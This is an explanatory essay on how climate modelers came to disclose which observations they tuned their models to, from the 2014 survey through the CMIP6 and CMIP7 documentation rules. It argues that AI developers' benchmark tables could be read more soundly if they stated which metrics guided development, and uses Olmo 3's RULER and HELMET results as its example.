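# Tuning disclosure in climate modeling as a model for reporting AI evaluations

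## How climate models and AI models are fitted and judged

Tuning disclosure is the practice, in climate science, of stating which observations a model was adjusted to match. Climate modelers have adopted it over roughly the past fifteen years. A model can agree with a measurement because it captures the process behind the measurement, or because its builders adjusted it until it agreed, and a reader who sees only the agreement cannot tell which. Readers of the test scores that AI companies publish are in a similar position, though how similar depends on how each kind of model is made.

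### What a climate model computes

A global climate model is a computer program that simulates the air, ocean, sea ice and land surface over decades or centuries. Its core is well-established physics, mainly the equations of fluid motion on a rotating sphere. Nobody can solve those equations exactly for a whole planet, so modelers divide the atmosphere and ocean into boxes, assign each box values such as temperature, wind and humidity, and compute how they change in small time steps. In *Are general circulation models obsolete?*, Balaji, Couvreux and colleagues (2022) put the width of a typical box at 50 km or less, compared with 500 km in Syukuro Manabe's pioneering work. Such a grid may have 20 million points, and a simulated century takes about three million steps, each covering about seventeen minutes of model time.

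They write the whole scheme in one line:

∂x/∂t = R(x) + U(x) + P(x) + F

Here x is the state of the system, all the numbers in all the boxes. R stands for the fluid motions large enough for the grid to resolve, and U for those too small. P covers other processes, such as water vapor condensing into cloud and sunlight heating the air. F is everything that acts on the system from outside, including volcanic eruptions and human emissions of carbon dioxide.

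R follows from the equations of motion, but U and P are harder to calculate. A fair-weather cloud is often less than a kilometer across, so one box can contain many clouds, but the model gives the whole box a single temperature and humidity. Modelers therefore use parameterizations, approximate formulas that estimate the combined effect of small processes from the average conditions in the box. One formula might estimate how much of the box is cloudy from its humidity and temperature. Another might treat all the cumulus clouds in the box as one rising plume of warm, moist air. Each formula contains parameters, such as how quickly that plume mixes with the air around it, and theory and measurement seldom determine their values precisely.

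A finer grid reduces this problem but does not remove it. Turbulence passes energy from large eddies to smaller ones, down to the scale of molecules, and Balaji and colleagues point out that this cascade has no natural gap where a modeler could safely stop. Even the newest global models, with grid boxes of 1 to 5 km, need formulas for how droplets and ice crystals form and fall.

*The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) defines tuning as the step after the equations and grid are fixed, when modelers choose parameter values that bring the model's output acceptably close to selected observations, called tuning targets. Other fields call this step calibration, but some climate modelers dislike that word because their adjustments also compensate for faults in the equations themselves.

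### The fall speed of ice crystals

High ice clouds cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back to space and warm it by trapping heat rising from below. The amount of this cloud in a model depends partly on how fast the ice crystals fall. Scientists can measure the speed of a single crystal, but the model uses one average speed for all the crystals in a box tens of kilometers wide. Hourdin and colleagues list that average among the quantities that have no counterpart in observation.

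If a modeler raises the fall speed of ice, ice drops out of the air sooner and the simulated planet has less ice cloud. The planet then reflects less sunlight and absorbs more, but it also loses more heat to space. These changes have opposite effects on temperature and do not cancel exactly, so the parameter is useful for tuning. Hourdin and colleagues compare four models that share the same formula for fall speed: one American, one German and two versions of a French one. In each, a scaling factor multiplies the speed while the sea surface stays at imposed temperatures. Absorbed sunlight and escaping heat both increase with the factor, and the difference between them is the planet's energy balance. The observed value for both is about 240 watts per square meter, give or take 4. The modelers look for a setting at which both flows are close to that value and nearly equal.

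Balancing a climate model's energy budget requires far more precision than cloud measurements can provide. A shift of one watt per square meter in the energy balance changes the global temperature of a typical model by 0.5 to 1.5 °C. Clouds have a net cooling effect of about 20 watts per square meter, a figure scientists know only to within several watts. An error of 5 percent in that effect, well inside the uncertainty, can therefore shift a model's temperature by about as much as the real planet has warmed since industrialization. According to *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, without tuning the models would "drift away from the observed state of the Earth's climate". In a 2014 survey that Hourdin and colleagues report, 22 of 23 modeling centers said that they adjust parameters to obtain properties such as this balance.

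Much of the tuning is manual. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) describes calibration as integral to model development but often ad hoc, with developers adjusting values by hand. *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model* started from a version of the German model ICON that had been changed many times without recalibration and had too little cloud. To get a manually tuned version for comparison, the researchers varied 13 parameters and drew on about 300 simulations.

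So far, machine learning has not removed the need for tuning. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026) describes a version of ICON in which a learned component replaces the usual formulas for cloud droplets and ice. This eliminates the fall-speed parameter, but any change to a model's physics upsets the balance of the whole model, so the team had to retune the remaining parameters. To keep the comparison fair, they also tuned the old version with the same method and targets. They still could not rule out that a different tuning strategy would have improved either version.

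*Tuning the climate of a global model* notes that climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, depends on parameters that modelers often use for tuning. Two teams can therefore meet the same tuning targets with different settings and project different amounts of future warming.

Most people who use those projections had no part in tuning the models. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) is an international program in which climate centers run the same experiments and share the results. The current round, its seventh, is called CMIP7. CMIP encourages each participating center to run eight core experiments, including one in which carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples and one that simulates the climate since the nineteenth century. According to *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and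 colleagues, 2025), the project has played a central part in every report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. Because the outputs are public, researchers can test ideas without running their own model, but they also inherit tuning decisions they never saw. Those decisions span many models, and Balaji and colleagues cite a count of 122 from 44 institutions.

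### How a language model is made

A language model also has parameters, but billions of them, and almost none has a physical meaning. They are the numerical weights of a neural network, a very large formula that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment). An automatic procedure sets the weights over several stages, rather than a person setting them one at a time. People decide what the procedure works on and when to stop it.

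Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the model's weights over an enormous body of text so that the token that actually comes next gets a higher probability. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

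In post-training, developers first train the base model further on selected examples of good answers. Then they usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the procedure changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The grade may reflect human preferences. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right. Developers alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so the tests influence the final model.

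The companies with the most capable models, known as frontier models, publish few details about them. Olmo 3, a family of smaller models from the Allen Institute for AI, is better documented. The institute released the data, the code and the intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed chronology of the work. The larger version has 32 billion weights. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first finished reasoning model, 47 of them spent on pretraining and two follow-up stages. The first follow-up stage used data richer in mathematics, code and question-and-answer material, and the second taught the model to handle long documents.

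During training, the Olmo team repeatedly saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. Each checkpoint is a complete model that can be run and tested. The team ran the mathematics-and-code stage twice in parallel, merged the two results and used evaluations to choose the final checkpoints. For the first step of post-training, they tried four learning rates (how far the weights move at each update) side by side for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming the choice. People therefore used test scores to choose among the sets of weights that the training procedure produced.

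Most of those scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. One benchmark may contain competition mathematics problems, and another may contain programming exercises with automatic checks. When a developer releases a model, it generally publishes a table of benchmark results, often in a longer document called a system card that also covers safety tests and known weaknesses. A cited metric is a score that a developer publishes as evidence of what its model can do or how safe it is. Like climate researchers reading CMIP output, the customers, journalists and regulators who read these tables have no part in the decisions behind them.

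### A match to a target and a pass on a test

Suppose a climate center reports that its model emits 240 watts of heat per square meter to space, matching satellite observations. If the team chose the crystals' fall speed to get that figure, the match is still desirable, because a model with the wrong energy balance would get many other things wrong, but it is poor evidence that the model's clouds are right. Before its retuning, the ICON version mentioned above could reach a reasonable balance between incoming and outgoing energy only by overestimating both. The two errors canceled, so a reader who took the balance for a successful prediction would have been misled about the model.

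Evidence about the clouds should come from an independent test, which compares the model with data that played no part in building, adjusting or choosing it. The same satellite record can be a tuning target for one center and a test for another, and only the builders know which, because neither the record nor the model's output shows it. A reader who doesn't know may credit a model with skill when it was merely fitted, or dismiss a real prediction as fitting. For this reason, *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) describes knowing the targets as essential.

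Olmo 3 is a clear example from AI. While training the model to handle long documents, the team used a benchmark called RULER to compare sources of documents, ways of packing them together and lengths of training. RULER has tasks such as finding one fact planted in a long stretch of irrelevant text. The team kept what raised the score, so they were tuning the model to do well on RULER. They ran a second benchmark, HELMET, only on the final checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues report both sets of results side by side, label RULER as the development suite and HELMET as held out, and note in a footnote that the two overlap a little, mostly on easy tasks.

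In this case the label works in the model's favor. On the longest inputs, about 65,000 tokens, the 32-billion-weight Olmo came fourth among five models of roughly its class on RULER, which its team had used to guide development, and third on HELMET, which the team had not. The gap between second and third place on HELMET was tiny, and one such comparison proves little, but the label at least lets readers make it. The table does not show whether the makers of the other four models also used RULER to guide development.

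Other tables often lack even that one label. A metric can influence a model through its training data, the choice among versions, or the rewards in reinforcement learning, and the final score looks the same in each case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that many common evaluations suffer from data contamination, meaning that models have been trained on the test questions. It also finds that the public and policymakers know little about how most advanced models are developed and evaluated, though it grants that some secrecy is needed to protect trade secrets. Climate modelers also had reasons not to discuss tuning, but they began to document it anyway. Requiring AI developers to disclose which metrics they aimed at might help readers of AI scores.

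## How climate modelers came to record their tuning

Climate centers shared their results long before they wrote down how they had tuned their models. Before the first intercomparison projects, in the 1980s, few people outside a center and its close collaborators analyzed its simulations, according to *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)* (Durack, Taylor and colleagues, 2025). By the early 2000s, researchers in the field expected open data. But the shared data included only the models' output, and each center could decide how much to say about how it had built its model.

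### Why modelers kept quiet

CMIP5, two rounds before the current one, had modeling centers describe their models in an online questionnaire. *Formal documentation for CMIP6* (2017), a plan written by ES-DOC, the service that gathers these descriptions, calls the questionnaire's volume "intimidating". But CMIP5 did not require centers to document their tuning strategy, Hourdin and colleagues note. At best, a center described it in one of the papers introducing its model. Those papers mostly covered what was new and rarely described the whole model. Anyone using the data had to fill the gaps with what ES-DOC calls "institutional wisdom", which often meant asking someone who knew.

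Hourdin and colleagues suggest two reasons why modelers did not report their tuning. Many saw it as an unavoidable but dirty part of the job, closer to engineering than to science, and did not think it belonged in a journal. Some may also have worried that explaining it would help people who wanted to discredit climate projections. Most of the paper's 15 authors build or study climate models, so they know the profession from inside, but they offer both reasons as conjecture and did not survey modelers about their motives.

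The paper also hints at a more ordinary obstacle. A few people with long experience of a given model held much of the knowledge about tuning it, and some of that knowledge was hard to put into words. The coauthors disagreed about whether to put the word "art" in the title, because some saw tuning as pure calibration that a good algorithm could take over, while others saw it as a craft learned through practice.

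### A paper from Hamburg

In 2012 Thorsten Mauritsen and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg published *Tuning the climate of a global model*. In *Tuning in to climate models*, a 2016 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, NASA climate modeler Gavin Schmidt called it perhaps the first paper to concentrate solely on tuning. He noted that earlier papers had mentioned tuning, but usually in a few lines within a longer description of a model.

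In a diagram that Hourdin and colleagues reproduce, the Hamburg group marked eight uncertain cloud processes that it frequently adjusted in its atmosphere model. These include the fall speed of ice, the rate at which cloud water turns into rain, and the rate at which rising plumes draw in the surrounding air.

In a passage that the climate scientist Judith Curry later quoted on her blog, Mauritsen and colleagues also argued that once modelers know a set of observations, they compare their output with it and make decisions based on the result, even if they never set out to tune to it. For this reason, they wrote, the warming of the twentieth century had already lost its value as a measure of model quality, and most other datasets "sooner or later meet the same destiny". On this view, a center that wants to know which of its tests are still independent has to keep track of which observations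 its developers looked at and when, including those nobody formally named as targets.

### The poll before Garmisch

In October 2014 the World Climate Research Programme, the body behind CMIP, helped organize a workshop on tuning in Garmisch-Partenkirchen, Germany. In the two months before the workshop, 23 modeling centers answered the survey mentioned earlier, in which all but one said they adjust parameters. Each center sent one reply, usually after several people had discussed it.

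The questionnaire listed 26 possible targets, and 70 percent of centers rated the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere as decisive. Global mean surface temperature came next, at 26 percent. Only eight targets were decisive or very important to about a third or more of the centers.

Centers also used similar methods. Some 83 percent adjusted the atmosphere and land with ocean surface temperatures fixed, and 74 percent adjusted the full model under 1850 conditions. Centers usually adjusted how the model represented clouds. About two-thirds frequently changed the formulas for droplets and ice crystals, and about half changed those for convection, the rising of warm, moist air.

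The centers accepted some kinds of tuning more than others. Every center at least somewhat agreed that tuning was justified, and 91 percent accepted tuning to the global temperature or the energy balance. Support fell to 70 percent for tuning to the amount of sea ice and to 52 percent for tuning to the climate's natural variability. Nearly all seemed to accept choosing a plausible value for an uncertain parameter, but according to RealClimate, two-thirds of the groups disagreed with flux corrections, which are artificial flows of heat or water that modelers once added to stop a simulated climate from drifting.

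Hourdin and colleagues warn that these centers were about to attend a meeting on tuning, so they may have been more comfortable with tuning than others. Still, most of the major groups replied. Percentages are little help, though, to someone comparing two particular models, who needs to know what each team did.

### What the modelers recommended

The workshop led to the 2017 paper by Hourdin and colleagues, which closes with requests to the centers preparing for CMIP6. The first request was for a separate document on each model's tuning strategy and targets, with a reference to it wherever researchers obtained the model's data.

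They asked centers to distinguish three levels of tuning in that document. A team may first tune a single formula, for instance by simulating one vertical column of the atmosphere and comparing its clouds with those in a much finer simulation. It then tunes a whole component, such as the atmosphere or the ocean, while holding the rest of the climate fixed. Finally, it connects the components and tunes the complete model. Values that work well at one level can cause problems at the next.

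For each component, centers were to report how they had weighed targets for the overall climate, such as the average pattern of rainfall, against targets for individual processes, such as how strongly simulated thunderstorms respond to humidity. Process targets are meant to catch errors that cancel out in the average. Centers were also to report conflicts between component tuning and the earlier tuning of single formulas.

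For the complete model, they asked how the center had obtained its energy balance. The balance depends less on a final correction if the atmosphere and ocean were each close to balance separately and stayed close once connected. They also asked how much the center had used the observed warming trend in tuning, a practice modelers disagreed about.

Hourdin and colleagues also asked that the document mention any parameter that a team had struggled with or pushed to its limits to cure a fault. A model that behaves well only when one parameter takes an extreme value may have a mistake in the formula that uses it. Developers would normally leave such struggles out of a paper, but Hourdin and colleagues considered them a valuable record of how uncertain the formula was.

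Their most ambitious suggestion was that centers produce two or more versions of a model that differ only in tuning. A team would change a parameter known to affect how strongly the model warms, keeping both the parameter and the warming within a plausible range, then retune everything else to the same targets by the same strategy. If both versions matched present observations but projected different futures, the difference would show how much the projections depended on the value chosen for that parameter. This would take far more computing than a written statement, and the paper notes that even the best-equipped centers have limited time and computing power for tuning between releases.

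The paper argued against everyone tuning the same way. If the whole field settled on one set of targets, the models would agree more closely without anyone understanding the climate better. The paper said this would "not reduce the uncertainty but only hide it". It called for centers to keep their different methods and describe them.

### The argument of 2016

The paper appeared online in the summer of 2016, and that October Paul Voosen covered the subject for a wider readership in *Science*. He reported that modelers were about to publish their tuning strategies for CMIP6, after years of avoiding the subject for fear of climate skeptics. Bjorn Stevens, a director of the Hamburg institute and a coauthor of its 2012 paper, told him that "the community became defensive". Voosen also reported that researchers hoped disclosure would help them tell, for example, whether the decline of Arctic sea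 ice in a model follows from its physics or from its tuning.

Schmidt, whom Voosen had interviewed, replied on RealClimate within days. He called the story of a taboo "demonstrably untrue", since modelers had discussed tuning in many papers and on RealClimate as early as 2008. But he agreed that the information had been hard to collect and compare across centers. He wrote that this mattered for analysts who give more weight to models that match observations well, because they may be rewarding a center for tuning to those observations.

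Schmidt's examples show that modelers did talk about tuning, but they don't contradict Stevens's account of how colleagues felt. Hourdin and colleagues, who were insiders, had raised the same fear as a possible explanation. Schmidt's and Stevens's accounts can both be true if modelers mentioned tuning to one another in technical papers but avoided drawing attention to it.

Voosen also wrote that Britain's Met Office, which sells forecasts driven by its climate model, could lose business if it disclosed too much about the code. Schmidt doubted that this was the Met Office's position. He acknowledged that some centers restrict access to their code, but thought they could not keep doing so indefinitely while taking part in comparisons that inform public policy.

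Curry responded to Voosen's article on November 5. She had complained in 2011 that climate assessments used some of the same observations to calibrate models and to validate them, and said colleagues had dismissed her as a "denier". She now welcomed the new openness but was angry about the delay. She argued that modelers' fear of their critics had kept them from developing good tuning practices and had left the people relying on their projections unaware of how uncertain those projections were. She asked how anyone could still defend highly confident conclusions about the causes of twentieth-century warming.

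The modelers' own paper lends some support to her complaint about the delay, since it says that researchers often ignored tuning when they compared models. The disclosures did not go far enough to answer her last question. Knowing that modelers tune is not enough to determine how much a particular conclusion depends on tuning. That would take the records that the centers were only then starting to write. The modelers' fear had some basis, since a prominent critic did use their openness to question central findings of climate science, but they went ahead with the documentation.

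### Six American centers

At the time of the argument, Schmidt was already working on a joint account of tuning at the six major US modeling centers, which he and his colleagues published in September 2017. They argued for openness because fitted results could be mistaken for skillful predictions. Schmidt had been blunter with Voosen, pointing out that these models informed American climate regulations and estimates of the economic damage from carbon dioxide. "This isn't a technical detail that doesn't have consequence," he said.

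The six centers had much in common, but they differed on some points that a phrase like "we tuned the energy balance" would conceal. The Earth now absorbs slightly more energy than it emits, by about 0.5 watts per square meter according to Hourdin and colleagues, because the oceans are taking up heat. Some centers tuned their models to this imbalance, and others to the near-balance expected before industrialization.

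The centers also differed in whether they explicitly used the historical record of change and whether they used weather forecasts to tune their models. In the forecasting method, a team starts the model from the observed weather on a given day and compares its forecast with the weather that followed. This can expose a faulty cloud formula within days, before errors elsewhere in the simulated climate obscure it.

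### The CMIP6 form

ES-DOC, short for Earth System Documentation, turned much of the 2017 advice into forms. Its plan gave every CMIP6 data file a web address for a page about the simulation, which linked to a description of the model. ES-DOC invited each center to appoint an officer to gather answers from its specialists. One form covered the model as a whole, and separate forms covered parts of it, such as the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice. In the blank whole-model form that ES-DOC (2018) prepared for a model from Tsinghua University in Beijing, six of the 85 items concern tuning.

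| Field | Required | What the center should enter |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Yes | The main targets and the reasons for them, the weight given to overall climate and to individual processes, conflicts with the tuning of single formulas, and any parameter pushed to its limits |
| Global mean metrics used | No | Global averages used in tuning |
| Regional metrics used | No | Regional averages and features such as ocean circulation |
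| Trend metrics used | No | Observed trends, such as those of the twentieth century |
| Energy balance | Yes | Whether the team reached it in the separate components or when connecting them |
| Fresh water balance | Yes | The same, for water |

The instructions for the first field follow the recommendations of Hourdin and colleagues so closely that they include a stray "on" from the original sentence. The recommendations were weakened mainly in the lists of targets. A center had to describe its main targets in free text, but the three fields that would let a researcher compare targets across models were optional. A blank under "trend metrics used" could mean that the center had ignored trends or that nobody had filled in the field.

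The whole-model form has no field for the parameters that a center changed. ES-DOC's *"Top Level" Information* records modelers' comments on a draft of the form. Alistair Sellar of the Met Office found the tuning section "broadly very good" and was relieved that it did not ask which parameters had been tuned. He explained that his center could not answer that question because it did not always work that way. At his request, ES-DOC changed "metric" to "metric/diagnostic". "Metric" suggests a single number, but much of the Met Office's tuning consisted of looking at maps and judging whether the patterns were right.

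Sea-ice specialists wanted more detail. In a request filed as *Tuning CMIP6 extension*, they asked which "knobs" each group had turned, what state of the ice it had aimed for, and whether it had tuned under the conditions of 1850 or in a simulation of more recent change. These were natural questions for people who use the data, but the Met Office's comment shows why a center might have trouble answering them. A team that changes several formulas at once and judges the result by eye may have no list of knobs to share unless someone kept notes.

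It is hard to tell how well the centers filled in the form. CMIP says that ES-DOC does not cover every CMIP6 model and that some entries are incomplete, but not how many models are missing or how many entries include anything about tuning. Online access to the collection is also down for technical reasons, although CMIP plans a sturdier replacement. For now, a researcher who follows the official route from the data to the tuning record may not reach it.

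The gaps probably arose partly because centers could release their data before finishing the documentation. The ES-DOC plan deliberately let them publish documents in any order, so the description of a simulation could go online before the description of the model behind it. Centers no longer had to finish everything at once, which had discouraged them in CMIP5. But they could also take part in CMIP6 with "required" fields left blank, or with no form at all.

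Some centers gave fuller accounts in journals. The Hamburg group, for example, published a whole paper on tuning the model it used for CMIP6. Such papers can explain reasons and failures at greater length than a form allows, but each center decides whether to write one.

### What CMIP7 asks for

CMIP7 enforces its documentation requirement, which CMIP6 did not, through a new record called the Essential Model Documentation. Hassell and Levavasseur (2024), in *Essential Model Documentation (EMD) for CMIP7*, argued that the record would be truly useful only if every model had one. They therefore announced that no center could publish a model's data in the CMIP archive without it. CMIP repeats the rule in its guidance for modelers, and in June 2026 it reminded them that the documentation was a required step (CMIP, 2026).

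The mandatory record contains nothing specific about tuning. For a whole model, CMIP (2026) lists fields for its name, family, release year, calendar, components and references, plus an optional general description. Other parts of the record describe the components and their grids in great detail. Researchers will be able to search for every model with an ocean grid finer than half a degree, as CMIP's *Registering a new item in the EMD* explains, but they will have no such way to find the models that were tuned to sea ice.

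This was probably a consequence of making the record universal. The first full version, *Essential Model Documentation (EMD)* (2025), is meant to help data users without heavily burdening data suppliers, and leaves further detail to the publications it cites. An honest account of tuning takes longer than picking a grid type from a menu and may involve several teams. Every center must cite at least one publication about its model, but CMIP7's documentation rules do not require that publication to describe the tuning.

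Tuning disclosure is a recommendation in climate science that some centers follow routinely, but CMIP7 does not require it. CMIP6 came closer to requiring it. Its form had good questions, but centers could release their data before answering them.

The guidance for people who evaluate the models has a similar gap. *Observational Data for Next-Generation Climate Model Evaluation* (Beadling, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) sets out 17 practices that a team working on CMIP7 drew up for comparing models with observations. They include using several sets of observations, making sure that model and instrument are measuring the same thing, and reporting uncertainties. They do not include checking whether the modelers had already tuned the model to the same observations.

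## Twentieth-century warming: a target for some models, a test for others

The warming since the nineteenth century gets more attention from outsiders than any other observation a modeler might tune to. Anyone who doubts a projection for 2100 will reasonably ask whether the same model gets the past right. Hourdin and colleagues call the warming a "de facto litmus test" for climate models. How much passing this test tells us about a model depends partly on whether the modelers tuned it to match the warming.

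### Two models with the same past

When outside influences on the climate grow gradually, Hourdin and colleagues approximate the resulting warming like this:

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

ΔT is the change in average surface temperature, in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius. F is the radiative forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance caused by outside influences such as carbon dioxide, in watts per square meter. κ (kappa) is the amount of heat that passes into the deep ocean for each degree of surface warming. The feedback parameter, λ (lambda), is the change in the energy balance for each degree of warming. It is negative because a warmer planet loses more energy to space. The extra energy F goes partly into the deep ocean (κΔT) and partly back to space (−λΔT), and the planet warms until the two add up to F.

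Hourdin and colleagues put the 2003 forcing at around 1.7 watts per square meter and the average value of κ − λ in climate models at about 2. Dividing 1.7 by 2 gives a warming of 0.85 K, a little less than the actual warming of about 1 K.

Now take two imaginary models, A and B. Their values for κ and λ both lie within the range found in real models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing so far, F (W/m²) | 1.36 | 2.04 |
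| Ocean heat uptake, κ (W/m² per K) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Feedback parameter, λ (W/m² per K) | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| κ − λ (W/m² per K) | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Warming so far | 0.85 K | 0.85 K |
| Long-run warming for doubled carbon dioxide | 4.6 K | 2.3 K |

The two models' warming so far is indistinguishable, but in the long run A warms twice as much as B. The last row gives their climate sensitivity. Once the deep ocean has warmed as much as the surface, it stops taking up heat, so κ drops out and the warming is −F/λ. Here F is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, commonly estimated at 3.7 watts per square meter.

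Two teams can disagree this much about past forcing because scientists don't know exactly how much greenhouse warming is offset by aerosols, tiny airborne particles that come largely from burning fuel. Aerosols have this effect because they reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Schmidt and colleagues put the forcing from greenhouse gases at around 3 watts per square meter, so aerosols and lesser influences must cancel about 1.6 watts of that in Model A and only about 1 in Model B.

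Governments are trying to clean up the air, so aerosol pollution is unlikely to keep growing, and carbon dioxide will dominate future forcing. If total forcing rose by another 2 watts per square meter, A would warm by 1.25 K and B by 0.83 K.

Only A's developers can say whether they adjusted its aerosols until the model warmed by 0.85 K. If they did, the match is poor evidence for A's sensitivity, because they could have reached the same warming with a very different λ by choosing F to suit. If they instead set the aerosols from other evidence, without looking at past temperatures, the match is stronger evidence, but only for the combination F/(κ − λ), not for each number separately.

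### Offsetting differences in real models

Real models have shown a similar pattern. Kiehl (2007), in *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, found that total human forcing differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, largely because their aerosol forcing differed by a factor of three. Models with high sensitivity tended to have low total forcing, so their simulations of the past differed less than their sensitivities would suggest. It looked as if some modelers had tuned their models to the observed warming, deliberately or not.

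Later evidence for this was weaker. Schmidt and colleagues report a correlation between aerosol forcing and sensitivity of only 0.24 in CMIP3 models and 0.19 in CMIP5 models, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. They consider these correlations too low to be evidence of general tuning.

An offset can also arise without tuning. Any model that warms by 0.85 K must have a forcing equal to 0.85 × (κ − λ), however its developers arrived at it, so a group of accurate models will show some trade-off between forcing and sensitivity, as Schmidt and colleagues point out. *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback* (Crook and Forster, 2011) found that models generally reproduced twentieth-century temperatures well "but for different reasons in each model". Differences in how the models' oceans store and transport heat played a considerable part.

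The CMIP5 models also did not match the record very closely. Schmidt noted on RealClimate that their warming between 1900 and 1999 ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C. He was responding to Voosen's statement in *Science* that modelers had calibrated nearly every model "precisely" to twentieth-century records. Such a wide spread rules out precise tuning across the field, but some centers could still have tuned their models to the record.

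### The same model with three different pasts

The Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL) in Princeton, New Jersey, has shown how much a single uncertain setting can change a model's simulation of past climate. CM3, the model it contributed to CMIP5, was its first to include the effect of aerosols on clouds. That effect was strong, and CM3 warmed by only 0.22 °C over the twentieth century, compared with 0.53 to 0.59 °C in observations.

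After the model was final, Golaz, Horowitz and Levy built two alternative versions of it (*Cloud tuning in a coupled climate model*, 2013). They mainly changed the size at which cloud droplets begin turning into rain, then adjusted other settings to restore the energy balance. CM3w, which had a weaker aerosol effect, warmed by 0.57 °C, while CM3c, which had a stronger one, hardly warmed. The aerosol effect differed by up to 1.2 watts per square meter between versions. With κ − λ at 2, the warming equation predicts a 0.6 K gap in warming for a difference of that size, very close to the actual gap between CM3w and CM3c.

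All three versions simulated nearly the same climate for 1981 to 2000. A center that tuned only to present-day conditions could have ended up with any of them.

CM3w fits the warming best, but its cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size than observations support. If GFDL had submitted CM3w without explanation, anyone ranking models by how well they match historical warming would have ranked it higher because of an unrealistic cloud setting.

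### What three centers did for CMIP6

The Max Planck Institute in Hamburg openly tuned its climate model to match the warming. In late 2013 its modelers finished correcting programming errors in the atmosphere model, and soon found that the model's sensitivity had roughly doubled, to about 7 K. The previous model, with a sensitivity of 3.5 K, had already warmed more than the real world. *Tuning the MPI‐ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* (Mauritsen and Roeckner, 2020) reports that the team did not want to bring the errors back and had no adjustable aerosol effect at the time to offset the extra warming, so it decided to lower the sensitivity to about 3 K.

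The team estimated the model's sensitivity by running the atmosphere alone for ten simulated years, running it again with the sea surface 4 K warmer, and comparing the energy balance. This took one night, whereas measuring the sensitivity of the full model would have taken weeks or months for each attempt, so the modelers could monitor the sensitivity as they changed the model. The most effective control was the rate at which shallow clouds mix with the air around them. At one point the sensitivity climbed back to nearly 5 K, and the team had to work out which settings were responsible. The finished model has a sensitivity of about 2.8 K, and on average its simulations follow the observed warming very well.

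Readers of the paper know that match is not an independent test. They also know that the 2.8 K is not an independent estimate of the real climate's sensitivity, because the team aimed for about 3 K based on its collective experience in 2014. This matters to anyone who estimates the real sensitivity by comparing many models.

Mauritsen and Roeckner also checked whether they could have kept the 7 K sensitivity and offset it with aerosols. In a simplified model, the higher sensitivity produced about 0.5 K too much warming. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square meter removed the excess but made the simulated world too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Aerosol cooling had grown until the 1970s and then leveled off, while greenhouse forcing kept rising, so the two could not cancel in every decade. The timing of the warming can therefore help distinguish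 models like A and B when the total cannot. Winton and colleagues (2020) similarly found that a simple estimate based on the historical warming in GFDL's later model CM4.0 greatly underestimated the model's sensitivity, but methods that used the detailed course of the warming identified it as probably too sensitive.

Britain's Met Office Hadley Centre made more limited use of the record. *Assessment of large-scale indices of surface temperature during the historical period* (Bodas-Salcedo, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports that the centre did not tune its CMIP6 models to historical warming, but did make changes to ensure that total present-day forcing was positive.

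Aerosols were again the problem, as Mulcahy, Jones and colleagues (2018) explain in *Improved Aerosol Processes and Effective Radiative Forcing in HadGEM3 and UKESM1*. In an early version, aerosols had a forcing of −2.75 watts per square meter, well outside the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's range of −1.9 to −0.1. (Models A and B would both fall inside it.) The total human forcing was −0.60, which would have cooled the simulated world. The developers required a positive total, citing the panel's certainty that the real forcing was positive and that the world had warmed.

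The team revised several parts of the model, including the range of droplet sizes in clouds, the amount of sunlight that soot absorbs and the natural sulfur emissions from the ocean. After some final cloud tuning, the total forcing was +0.75. There were independent scientific reasons for the revisions. For example, ground measurements had shown that the model's aerosols absorbed too little sunlight. But the team looked for these faults because the model had failed a requirement based partly on the observed warming. That requirement excluded models that would cool, but did not specify how much an acceptable model should warm.

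The Hadley Centre has since changed its approach. Its developers have agreed to run a few historical simulations in the final stage of development, which lets them change a model if its warming looks wrong. A statement about the Centre's CMIP6 models may therefore not hold for their successors.

The Institut Pierre-Simon Laplace (IPSL) in Paris did not use historical simulations to develop its CMIP6 model, Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues report. It used the record only after the model was finished, to choose a lead run. Centers run the same model several times from different starting conditions because natural fluctuations make each run different. Hourdin and colleagues estimate that these fluctuations typically change a century's warming by about 0.1 K in either direction. IPSL chose its lead run from about the first twelve, using a few key observations of the historical period.

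That choice mattered because the model has large natural fluctuations lasting centuries. Bonnet, Boucher and colleagues (2021) found in *Presentation and evaluation of the IPSL-CM6A-LR ensemble of extended historical simulations* that some of the model's runs were consistent with the observed changes in surface temperature, sea ice and ocean heat. Someone who downloads only the lead run will probably see a better match to observations than the model usually produces.

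*Presentation and evaluation of the IPSL‐CM6A‐LR climate model* (Boucher, Servonnat and colleagues, 2020) reports a sensitivity of 4.8 K for IPSL's model. The Hamburg model's sensitivity is 2.8 K. Both centers can show simulations that resemble the twentieth century, although their models differ in long-run warming almost as much as A and B do.

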